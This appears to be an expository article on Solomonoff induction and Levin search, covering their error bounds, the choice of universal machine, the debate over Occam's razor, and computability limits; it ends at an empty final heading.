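# Solomonoff induction and Levin search as models of ideal learning, and whether building them is dangerous

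## What Solomonoff induction and Levin search are

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those whose output doesn't match the data. Levin search is a method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs every program side by side, giving shorter ones more time, until one prints an answer that passes the check. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published his idea in 1964, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published the theorem behind Levin search in 1973. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and plain Levin search is too slow for almost any practical purpose. Researchers study Solomonoff induction as an ideal of how much a learner could get out of its data, and Levin search as an ideal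 of how fast a search could go without knowing in advance which method works.

### Predicting a sequence of bits

The basic task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a precise rule that takes the bits seen so far and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. Text, images and measurements can all be encoded in bits, so the restriction to bits excludes little. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of learning from experience can be converted into this kind of prediction task, including forecasting tomorrow's weather and sorting objects into classes.

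Predictors are usually compared by log loss, a penalty in bits equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0.99 gives about 0.0145 bits. A predictor that gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Over a sequence of 1,000 binary outcomes, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 has a total loss of 1,000 bits, while a learner that spots a pattern early might lose ten bits and almost nothing afterwards. Information efficiency is how much a learner's predictions improve per bit of data, regardless of the computation used. Solomonoff induction serves as an ideal of information efficiency.

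Solomonoff induction learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to sequences, and gives each one a starting weight, called its prior. When a bit arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Its prediction for the next bit is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

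The rule doesn't fix the starting weights, or prior. Solomonoff proposed one prior for all circumstances. By contrast, on what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view," rationality requires coherent probabilities but leaves the prior open, so a prior is a set of assumptions that is good in some circumstances and bad in others.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff started with the universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. If we choose one such machine and write its programs as strings of bits, every program has a length, and every pattern that a computer can generate is the output of at least one program.

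The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine:

K(x) = the smallest l(p) among programs p that output x

where l(p) is the length of p. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'", next to one that presumably has no description shorter than itself. Most strings are of the second sort, as a count shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

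A different universal machine gives different lengths, but an object's complexities on any two machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This is because a program that translates from one machine to the other has a fixed length. This result, the invariance theorem, is the basis for calling Kolmogorov complexity objective. Sterkenburg warns that the constant still matters, because someone who picks the machines after the sequence can make the gap between the two complexities as large as they like. Program length is therefore meaningful only relative to one machine, fixed before the data come in.

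The universal prior turns length into probability. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), which halves with each extra bit, and the prior probability of some data x is the total weight of the programs that output it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

(Strictly, the sum leaves out any program that only adds extra bits to a shorter one already in it.) As Hutter explains, M(x) is also the probability that the universal machine's output starts with x when fair coin flips determine its program. Any particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries, and any particular hundred-bit program practically never does. The shortest programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

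Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction from this prior. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is b equals M(xb)/M(x). This is the share of the weight on programs consistent with x that belongs to those that output b next. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a compromise between Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who held that one should keep only the simplest. The universal prior keeps every consistent theory but gives simpler ones more weight.

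The sum also includes probabilistic hypotheses such as "each bit is 1 with probability 0.7", because a program can use the later coin flips on its input as a source of randomness. Sterkenburg sets out a theorem that one can write the universal prior equally well as a weighted average of all the probabilistic hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

### One update by hand

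Suppose that only four programs matter on some invented machine. All four print forever.

| Program | Length | Output | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 bits | 000000… | 1/8 = 32/256 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 010101… | 1/32 = 8/256 |
| 01, then ones | 6 bits | 011111… | 1/64 = 4/256 |
| 0101, then ones | 8 bits | 010111… | 1/256 |

The weights add up to 45/256. All four programs correctly predict that the first bit is 0, so the log loss is zero and the weights don't change. For the second bit, "Zeros" has 32/45 of the total weight and the other three programs, which predict a 1, have the remaining 13/45, so the probability of a 1 is 29%. The bit is 1, which adds 1.79 bits of log loss and permanently eliminates "Zeros".

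Thirteen parts remain. "Alternate" and "0101, then ones" both have 0 as their third bit and hold 9 parts between them, so the probability of a 0 is 9/13, or 69%. The third bit is 0, which adds a loss of 0.53 bits and eliminates "01, then ones". The two that remain both have 1 as their fourth bit, so that bit adds no loss.

The data now read 0101, and the two remaining programs fit them equally well but predict different fifth bits. "Alternate" holds 8 of the 9 parts, so the predictor gives a 0 the probability 8/9, or 89%. If a 0 comes, the predictor loses a further 0.17 bits, "Alternate" is the only program left, and the predictor loses nothing more while the alternation lasts. The total loss is 2.49 bits, exactly minus the logarithm of the share that "Alternate" held at the outset (8/45). The general bounds on Solomonoff induction's errors come from this arithmetic.

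Both programs reproduced the data perfectly, so the 8-to-1 preference at the end came only from their lengths. "Alternate" is three bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Among programs that fit the data, the ranking depends entirely on length, and therefore on the choice of machine.

A real universal machine has infinitely many programs, so the sum can never be finished. Some programs run for a very long time before they print their next bit, others never print it, and no general test can tell the two apart. Solomonoff induction is only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that settle on the right probability, but one never knows how close the current guess is. Anyone who wants actual numbers has to use time-bounded induction, a computable stand-in that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

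### Levin search and the contrast between the two ideals

Levin search runs all programs at once, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the computing time. The search tests every answer a program prints and stops at the first one that passes.

Levin search needs problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Levin's 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* defined these problems: given x, find some y of comparable length such that a quick algorithm can confirm that y fits x. One of his examples is finding a relabelling that turns one network into another. Another is choosing a given number of sets from an overlapping collection so that they still cover everything the full collection covers. Levin search is a universal method for such problems. It tries all programs in a fixed order of effort and is as fast as the best of them, up to a stated overhead.

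Solomonoff induction and Levin search both use a universal machine and a factor of two for each bit of program length, but they differ in how they treat running time. Solomonoff induction ignores it, using unlimited computation to learn from less data. A 50-bit program that takes a billion years to print its next bit has the same weight as one that takes a microsecond. Levin search takes running time into account, so that adding one bit to a program's length lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

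The two methods also have different requirements: Solomonoff induction needs data, and Levin search needs a way to check answers. A weather forecaster can't check today whether it will rain tomorrow, so Levin search can't help her unless someone first recasts the problem as one with checkable answers. Someone factoring a large number doesn't need more data, because the number already determines its factors. She needs time to find them, and she can check any proposed answer by multiplication.

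### Origins

Solomonoff first described his idea in a 1960 report. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) set out four models of prediction, one of which derived prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. He acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented."

Solomonoff's measure of complexity was a by-product of his work on induction. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin each found it independently, publishing it in 1965 and 1969. Solomonoff's papers drew little notice until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, by Péter Gács and Paul Vitányi. By then it was too late to change the measure's name, Kolmogorov complexity. Levin, Kolmogorov's student, gave the universal prior its rigorous mathematical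 form in 1970 and 1971.

Levin search came out of a different concern. Since the 1950s Soviet researchers had argued about *perebor*, the Russian word for brute-force search, and about whether some problems allow nothing better. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, who took part in those arguments, recalls that Levin reported his results to seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. The journal received Levin's paper on 7 June 1972 and printed it in 1973, which is why both years turn up in the literature. (Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024), for instance, speaks of a 1971 paper.)

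The paper's main result was that some search problems are at least as hard as every other problem of the kind. These are now called NP-complete problems, and Stephen Cook discovered them independently in North America. The theorem about optimal search takes up one sentence near the end. It states that every problem in Levin's class has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and an added term that depends on the length of the input. Trakhtenbrot thinks the theorem never got the attention it deserved, partly because the main result overshadowed it and partly because Levin did not describe the algorithm. Trakhtenbrot's colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, and one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980.

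Solomonoff's predictor observes but does not act. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined it with decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to get an agent that acts. The agent, which Hutter later named AIXI, does not know which environment it is in, so it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over possible environments according to a universal prior. It learns much as the predictor in the hand-worked example did. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the process as eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history so far.

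Hutter regards AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But it is uncomputable, so he also defined AIXItl, a version that limits time to t and program length to l. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he puts its computation time on the order of t × 2^l. Even when l is only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

### Three open questions

In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi credits Solomonoff with a partial solution to an old problem, since one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. Solomonoff thought it could serve as a "gold standard" for learning systems. Sterkenburg doubts that the standard guides anyone, because for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Whether the ideal can guide a real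 learner depends on what one can prove about a particular machine and a modest amount of data.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Levin search has a large constant factor, but neither limit determines how well a simplified version might do on problems of ordinary size.

Writers on AI safety have disputed since 2008 whether building such a version is risky. Their disagreement depends heavily on the other two questions, because a program that needs 10^30 steps to match a textbook method poses little danger by itself, but one that could infer a great deal about its surroundings from a few observations might be dangerous.

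## What is proved about how little data Solomonoff induction needs

If a 100-bit program generates a sequence, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on it is at most 100 bits, even if the sequence is a billion bits long. The proof is short, and most other results on how much data Solomonoff induction needs build on this bound.

### The central guarantee

Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture, which is a weighted average of its hypotheses. If the hypotheses are h₁, h₂ and so on, with starting weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the mixture gives the data x the probability

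m(x) = w₁ × h₁(x) + w₂ × h₂(x) + …

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For any hypothesis h with starting weight w, therefore,

m(x) ≥ w × h(x)

The mixture has a property called dominance. For example, if a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives every sequence at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

To get from probabilities to losses, note that the probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits one at a time. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total log loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x as a whole. Taking logarithms of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

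total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + log(1/w)

Sterkenburg calls the gap between the two losses the regret. The limit on this regret holds for every sequence, however long, and proving it requires no assumption about where the data came from.

Under the universal prior, a program of k bits has a weight of 2^(−k), so log(1/w) is k, and the predictor loses at most one bit for each bit of program length. In the hand-worked example, "Alternate" was five bits long, so the guaranteed limit on the loss was five bits. The actual loss was 2.49 bits, because only four programs shared the weight, which gave "Alternate" a starting share of 8/45 instead of 1/32.

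### A sequence from a 100-bit program

If a 100-bit program, about as much information as twelve typed characters, prints the data, then M(x) never falls below 2^(−100), so the total log loss never exceeds 100 bits. Giving every bit a probability of 1/2 would lead to a loss of a million bits on a million-bit sequence.

Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. The programs' weights give the same limit. The true program starts with at least 2^(−100) of the total weight. Whenever the true bit has a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight is on programs that don't predict it. Removing those programs at least doubles the true program's share. That share can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 100 times.

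Smaller shortfalls can happen more often. The predictor can give the true bit a probability of 90% or less at most 657 times, and 99% or less at most 6,896 times. Over the whole sequence, the probabilities it gives to wrong bits add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, because 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gives to the true bit. Someone who guessed each bit at random using the predictor's probabilities could therefore expect at most about 69 wrong guesses, however long they went on. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the general bound, k × ln 2 plus a constant.

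Averaging over hypotheses is important for learning from little data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that an error made by averaging eliminates about half of the candidate hypotheses, while an error made by betting on the single best hypothesis may eliminate only one. With a billion equally weighted candidates, averaging needs about 30 such errors to find the right one, and betting on the best one could in principle need almost a billion.

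### Random sources

Many processes are partly random, and even a predictor that knows their true probabilities keeps incurring some loss. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible predictor loses an average of 0.88 bits per toss. By dominance, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most about the length of the shortest program that describes the source.

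In 1978 Solomonoff proved a related bound on squared error. Take the difference at each step between the predictor's probability for a 0 and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares over all time. If μ is the source and K(μ) is the length of its shortest program, the expected total is at most

K(μ) × 0.35, plus a constant

where 0.35 is the natural logarithm of √2. (Some authors count the error on both symbols and get a figure twice as large.)

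The proof starts from the regret bound, which implies that the expected extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities adds up to no more than about K(μ) bits over all steps. The expected extra loss at each step is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A standard inequality, which Li and Teng (2026) use as a lemma in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, then limits the total squared error, counted on both symbols, to ln 2 times the total divergence.

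For a 100-bit source, the bound on the expected sum of squared errors is about 35, leaving aside the constant. The expected number of times the predictor's probability is off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 3,500. Because the sum is finite even over an infinite sequence, the errors must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with total probability zero.

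The exceptions include some Martin-Löf random sequences, on which Solomonoff's predictor can go wrong. These sequences pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind, so they look entirely typical of their source. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence (2020)* proposes predicting instead with the one computable distribution that best explains the data so far. This keeps the expected squared error finite, as well as the error along every Martin-Löf random sequence.

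Measured by the number of mistakes, learning is slower when the data are noisy. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound for someone who makes decisions from the mixture's predictions. The square root of that person's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the best achievable loss by at most √(2 × ln(1/w)). Suppose a source has a 100-bit description and is so noisy that even the best guesser is wrong 30% of the time. In 10,000 guesses, the best guesser makes 3,000 errors, and the bound for Solomonoff induction is about 4,430. In a million guesses, the figures are 300,000 and about 313,000. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the same pattern, with an excess of the order of the square root of the number of unavoidable errors. On a computable sequence without noise, the total number of errors is finite.

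### Why this is a benchmark of information efficiency

Any computable rule for predicting bits is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture. If a weather service runs a forecasting program of ten million bits, the program can get ahead of Solomonoff induction by at most about ten million bits of log loss over its whole lifetime, whatever the weather does. This holds for every rival program at once. (It holds for the exact predictor, which nobody can run.)

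A counting argument shows that no other method could do much better on every sequence. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and the probabilities a predictor gives them can't add up to more than 1, so its average loss over those strings is at least 100 bits. Each string, followed by endless zeros, is the output of a program only slightly longer than 100 bits. So every predictor, computable or not, must lose at least 100 bits on some sequence that a program of roughly that length can generate. A predictor can do better on sequences its designer favours, but only by doing worse on others.

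The benchmark assumes that the learner sees the data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the example of one symbol repeated forever. A learner who sees the symbol once can copy it from then on, but one who is told only whether each guess was right may have to try every symbol in the alphabet. With such feedback, the bounds can be on the order of 2^K instead of K, or about 10^30 instead of 100 for a 100-bit source.

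### The guarantee limits total error, not its timing

A low loss so far does not guarantee that the next prediction will be good. Suppose a program prints a billion zeros and then fifty arbitrary bits that it has stored. Solomonoff induction will predict the zeros with growing confidence and make almost no errors for a billion steps. It will then lose about fifty bits in quick succession, or more if the change itself comes as a surprise. Its total loss will still be within the program's length.

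The errors can also come early. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated image, whose shortest description is about a million bits. The bound on total errors is on the order of a million. But after the learner has seen the image once, a short program can generate the rest by copying it, so the learner can make few further errors.

They express this with conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ|x), which is the length of the shortest program for μ when the program can read the past data x. After n observations, the expected future error (which they measure with a different squared distance) is at most

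(K(μ|x) + K(n)) × ln 2, plus a constant

If the past already contains most of the information needed to describe the source, the first term is small. If the future will be very different from the past, the term can be almost as large as the initial K(μ). This is the relevant bound for what a learner could infer from a handful of observations, and it depends on how much those observations reveal about their source.

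For a single prediction after n ones in a row, Solomonoff induction gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. Oddly, this makes a zero slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers are more likely to mark something significant. The probability is tiny in both cases, and the bound on total error limits how often it can rise.

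### When only some of the bits are predictable

The bounds so far count errors on every bit, but often we care about only some of those bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of labelling films as black-and-white or colour, where each film file in the data is followed by its label. A short program can label the films, but any realistic description of which films appear would be very long. The standard bound is large here because it covers the films as well as the labels.

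Earlier work had shown that errors on bits fixed by a computable pattern, such as these labels, tend to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of these errors can still grow without limit, even when the correct label is always 0, so it has no bound that depends only on the length of the sorting program. The sum grows slowly, and their upper limit on it is only a little above the square of the logarithm of the number of bits. The sum of squared errors stays finite. Their upper limit on that sum is exponential in the length of the pattern's program for general patterns, but only polynomial for labelling rules that run within a fixed time limit.

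This makes the 100-bit example less representative of learning in practice, because the program in that example accounts for every bit. In a stream from a camera or a text archive, a short rule may account for a few bits among many that have no short description. The guarantee for those few bits is much weaker than one bit of loss per bit of rule.

### The choice of machine

The program's length of 100 bits was measured on one particular universal machine. If another machine needs a 2,000-bit translator to run the same program, the bound on that machine is 2,100 bits. The difference hardly matters for a sequence of a million bits. But someone who gives every bit a probability of 1/2 loses only 500 bits on a 500-bit sequence, so a bound of 2,100 bits doesn't guarantee any learning there. The choice of machine therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is when an ideal of information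 efficiency should be most informative.

The translator could also be far longer than 2,000 bits if the machine is picked after seeing the data, as Sterkenburg warns. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a "philosophical nuisance". A machine on which a long, patternless string has a one-bit program must have that string built into it, and nobody would design such a machine without already knowing the string. Rathmanner and Hutter propose accepting only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit that no reference machine has been agreed on, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, lists the free choice of machine among its puzzles and asks whether it makes complexity subjective. One commenter there doubts that Turing machines are neutral between theories, because they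 seem to favour discrete processes over the continuous fields of Maxwell's equations.

Rathmanner and Hutter's other remedy is to put everything already known before the new data. If the predictor has first been given all of science, the sequence is long and the choice of machine has little remaining effect. That seems right, but such a predictor is no longer learning from little data, because it has learned from a vast amount beforehand. Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of universal machines there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. When the source is computable, such sequences have a total probability of zero.

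### Data without a computable source

Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A universally reliable method does almost as well as someone who knows the true source, whatever the source is. A universally optimal method does almost as well as any other possible method, whatever the data are.

Solomonoff's squared-error bound guarantees reliable prediction only if the source of the data is computable. Calling the bound universal without qualification requires assuming that nature produces data only in computable ways, an assumption that Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

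The regret bound is an optimality claim that needs no assumption about the source, but it compares Solomonoff induction only with computable predictors. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, if any computable predictor does well on a source, Solomonoff induction does too, with extra loss of roughly that predictor's length. The bound therefore covers many sources that are not strictly computable. For example, a coin's bias might be a number that no program can calculate, but a simple rule based on counting heads would still learn to predict the flips well.

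*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a harder case, in which an alien offers us a device that it says can answer questions no program can answer. We would give the claim some small probability, but Solomonoff induction gives it zero because no computable hypothesis describes such a device. The post argues that widening the set of hypotheses only moves the problem to a stronger device. This is a real gap in the hypotheses the predictor covers, but it is less clear that the gap would increase its losses. If a program could form the same expectations about the device as we do, that program is in the mixture, and our total loss could not be lower than Solomonoff induction's by more than the program's length.

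### Does simplicity do any of the work?

Sterkenburg argues that the proofs about Solomonoff induction do not support Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, although many accounts present the method as a proof, or at least a vindication, of it. The proofs rest on dominance, which requires only that each hypothesis has some positive weight, not that shorter programs get larger weights. Accordingly, *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the convergence and error bounds to arbitrary sets of hypotheses with arbitrary weights.

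Sterkenburg also draws on the theorem that the universal prior has several equivalent descriptions. Every predictor built by feeding fair coin flips to universal machines can also be built with suitably biased coins, but then the link between probability and program length disappears. Since the predictors are the same, Sterkenburg doubts that the link explains why they work.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend Occam's razor partly with an everyday example. If your watch shows one o'clock, it might be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow, or it might be ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands as a joke. These explanations all fit what you see, and someone who took them equally seriously couldn't use a watch to tell the time. Rathmanner and Hutter apply the same reasoning to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods do equally badly when averaged over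 every possible data set. That average treats patternless data as being as likely as patterned data, which they consider an absurd description of our world.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a mathematical argument for Occam's razor. Suppose that some program of exactly L bits produces the data, and treat all such programs as equally likely. A program that needs only k bits can be filled out to L bits in 2^(L−k) ways, because the leftover bits can be anything. Each bit saved therefore doubles a program's share of the total. An assumption that seemed to favour no program leads to a preference for simpler ones, and they regard this as a fundamental justification of the razor. Sterkenburg's objection applies here too, because treating all strings of L bits as equally likely is the fair-coin assumption, and other starting points lead to the same family of predictors.

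Sterkenburg has the better argument about whether Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds, since any positive weight is enough. But the amount of data it needs depends on the weight w, because the regret bound is log(1/w). There are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so every prior has to give almost all of them very little weight. The universal prior has one advantage here. No computable prior can give any hypothesis more than a constant times its universal weight, so none can improve on the universal prior's regret bound by more than a fixed number of bits. The constant depends on the machine and the rival prior, so this advantage is also weakest when data are scarce.

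Whether short programs describe the processes we want to predict is an empirical question. Rathmanner and Hutter offer some evidence that they often do: fractal compression, which looks for simple repeating structure, works particularly well on pictures of natural scenery, and numbers with short descriptions appear more often on the internet. This makes it plausible that the world has a great deal of structure. It doesn't show whether the source of a particular data set has a description of a hundred bits or a hundred million, and the guarantee is a million times weaker in the second case.

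## What is proved about computing Solomonoff induction

No computer, however fast, can run Solomonoff induction exactly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a program can generate. Any real predictor must therefore lack some of Solomonoff induction's guarantees, and we can say fairly precisely which ones.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

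Take any predictor that a program can run, and build a sequence against it as follows.

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far and note the probability it gives to a 1.
2. If that probability is above 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Add the bit to the sequence and start again.

The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. Always assigning probability 1/2 to each outcome would do at least as well. Yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own generates the sequence.

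The defeating sequence can be very simple. For a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2, it is an endless run of ones. A slightly more sophisticated predictor counts the ones and zeros so far, adds one to each count, and uses the resulting proportion of ones as the probability that the next bit is 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the next bit is 0, which brings it back to 1/2. This repeats, so the defeating sequence is 101010….

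Solomonoff induction learns all such sequences. A predictor whose program is 10,000 bits long loses at least a million bits over the first million steps of the sequence built against it, while Solomonoff induction loses little more than 10,000 bits over the same steps.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that no program can compute Solomonoff induction. If a program could, we could build the sequence against it, and some program of k bits would generate that sequence. The regret bound would then limit the total loss to k bits. But the construction forces a loss of at least one bit per step, so the loss would exceed k bits after k + 1 steps, a contradiction.

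Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the aim of this programme to be a "universal learning machine". Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. The construction shows that no machine can meet both requirements.

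One of Putnam's examples was a law that makes the objects at prime-numbered positions red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a faithful model of those methods should be able to do so too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the law seriously, and that he wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of the ones just before it. This restriction avoids the proof only because the restricted predictor is no longer meant to be universal.

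Putnam also thought that working scientists escape the problem, because they wait for people to propose hypotheses and accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this procedure needs an outside supply of hypotheses, and that no program can supply all the computable ones. A Bayesian who gets the same supply does just as well. I find no gap in that reply, because the limit applies to every method of learning, whether or not it uses probabilities.

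The conflict gets worse if the hypotheses are sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural schemes for assigning probabilities to such sentences produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define. One reason is that these schemes give every arithmetical truth a probability of 1, so a formula for the probabilities would also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The most natural weaker scheme allows definable probabilities but not computable ones.

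### How Solomonoff and Levin widened the class

The most obvious universal predictor is a weighted average of all computable predictors. Solomonoff described it in 1964 and noted that it isn't computable. This is because no program can list exactly the predictors that always return an answer.

The same difficulty arises with functions on whole numbers. If a program could list all the computable functions that always return a number, and no others, we could define a function g whose value at n is the value of the nth function at n, plus one. Then g would be computable and always return a number, so it would be on the list, say in position 17. But then g(17) would equal g(17) + 1, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

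Listing all programs, including those that sometimes run forever, avoids the contradiction. Such a list is easy to make because programs are strings of bits. Program 17 may now run forever on input 17, in which case g(17) has no value.

Levin did the same for probabilities by allowing hypotheses whose programs may stop printing but keep running. If a program prints x and then nothing more, its weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than the probability of x. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Allowing these programs also means that we can only approach the values of M from below. To estimate M(x), we start from zero, run all programs in parallel, and add 2^(−length) whenever a program finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that a program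 can approach from below in this way is called semicomputable.

The universal prior belongs to Levin's wider class and dominates every member of it. The class of computable predictors cannot contain such a universal element.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than the prior

To predict the next bit, a user needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is the probability that the bit is 1 given the string x so far. Estimates of both numbers rise as more programs finish, so the estimated ratio can go up or down.

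Suppose that after an hour the programs that have printed x weigh 10/256 in total, and those that then printed a 1 weigh 9/256. The estimated probability of a 1 is 90%. Then a slow four-bit program, with a weight of 16/256, finishes printing x followed by a 0, and the estimate falls to 9/26, or 35%. A day later an even slower three-bit program prints x followed by a 1, and the estimate rises to 41/58, or 71%. The estimates eventually settle, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. The probability they settle on is therefore limit-computable but not semicomputable.

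Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no program can approach these predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which again constructs a sequence that the predictor fails on. If such a program existed, we could use it to build the sequence as follows. We start with a run of ones and compute ever better lower bounds on the probability of another 1, trying longer and longer runs, until the bound for some run exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of ones is computable and the predictor learns it. We put a 0 after that run, then add ones again until a bound exceeds 1/2, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2 at each of its infinitely many zeros. Solomonoff induction must converge on every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

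The proof relies on lower bounds being permanent. Once a lower bound exceeds 1/2, the true probability does too. An estimate that is only limit-computable might exceed 1/2 and later fall back below it, so this construction can't use such an estimate.

One might hope to remove the difficulty by repairing the leak. Leike and Hutter compared the original prior with two repaired versions:

| Version of the universal prior | Probability of a whole string | Probability of the next bit |
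|---|---|---|
| As defined | Semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| Rescaled at each step so that the two next-bit probabilities add up to 1 | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

Rescaling keeps the ratio between the probabilities of a 1 and a 0, and the rescaled prior predicts just as well, but the prior itself becomes harder to compute. Removing the programs that eventually go silent makes computation even harder, because one would have to know which programs print forever. (Leike and Hutter prove the negative results in the last row for specific universal machines.) According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent AIXI is not limit-computable by default, but it becomes limit-computable if we accept actions whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

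Sterkenburg doubts that the wider class gained much. Solomonoff induction still fails if we require a computable predictor. Without that requirement, the plain average over all computable predictors is simpler, its probabilities sum to one, and it also converges on every computable source. I think Levin's construction still has an advantage, because a program can at least approach the prior from below, but that advantage doesn't extend to predictions.

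### Would a halting oracle help?

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. With one, we could calculate Solomonoff's predictions to any accuracy. We write a program that adds up M(x) from below and stops once the total exceeds 1/2, then use the oracle to check whether it stops. Depending on the answer, we test 1/4 or 3/4 next, and so on. Twenty checks locate M(x) to within a millionth, and more checks narrow it further. Doing the same for M(x1) gives us the prediction, M(x1)/M(x).

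This would give us a working predictor that learns every sequence an ordinary program can generate. But Putnam's construction would still apply. A program with access to the same oracle could run our predictor and print the less likely bit each time. Our predictor would fail to learn the resulting sequence, so no ordinary program could generate it. Sterkenburg points out that the same thing happens with every stronger oracle in the standard hierarchy.

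Ord and Tien Kieu make a related point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*: a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A stronger machine could compute the diagonal functions of weaker ones without contradiction. So an oracle would solve the problem if the data come from ordinary programs, but the problem would return if the data might come from other oracles.

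### What to do if you have to predict today

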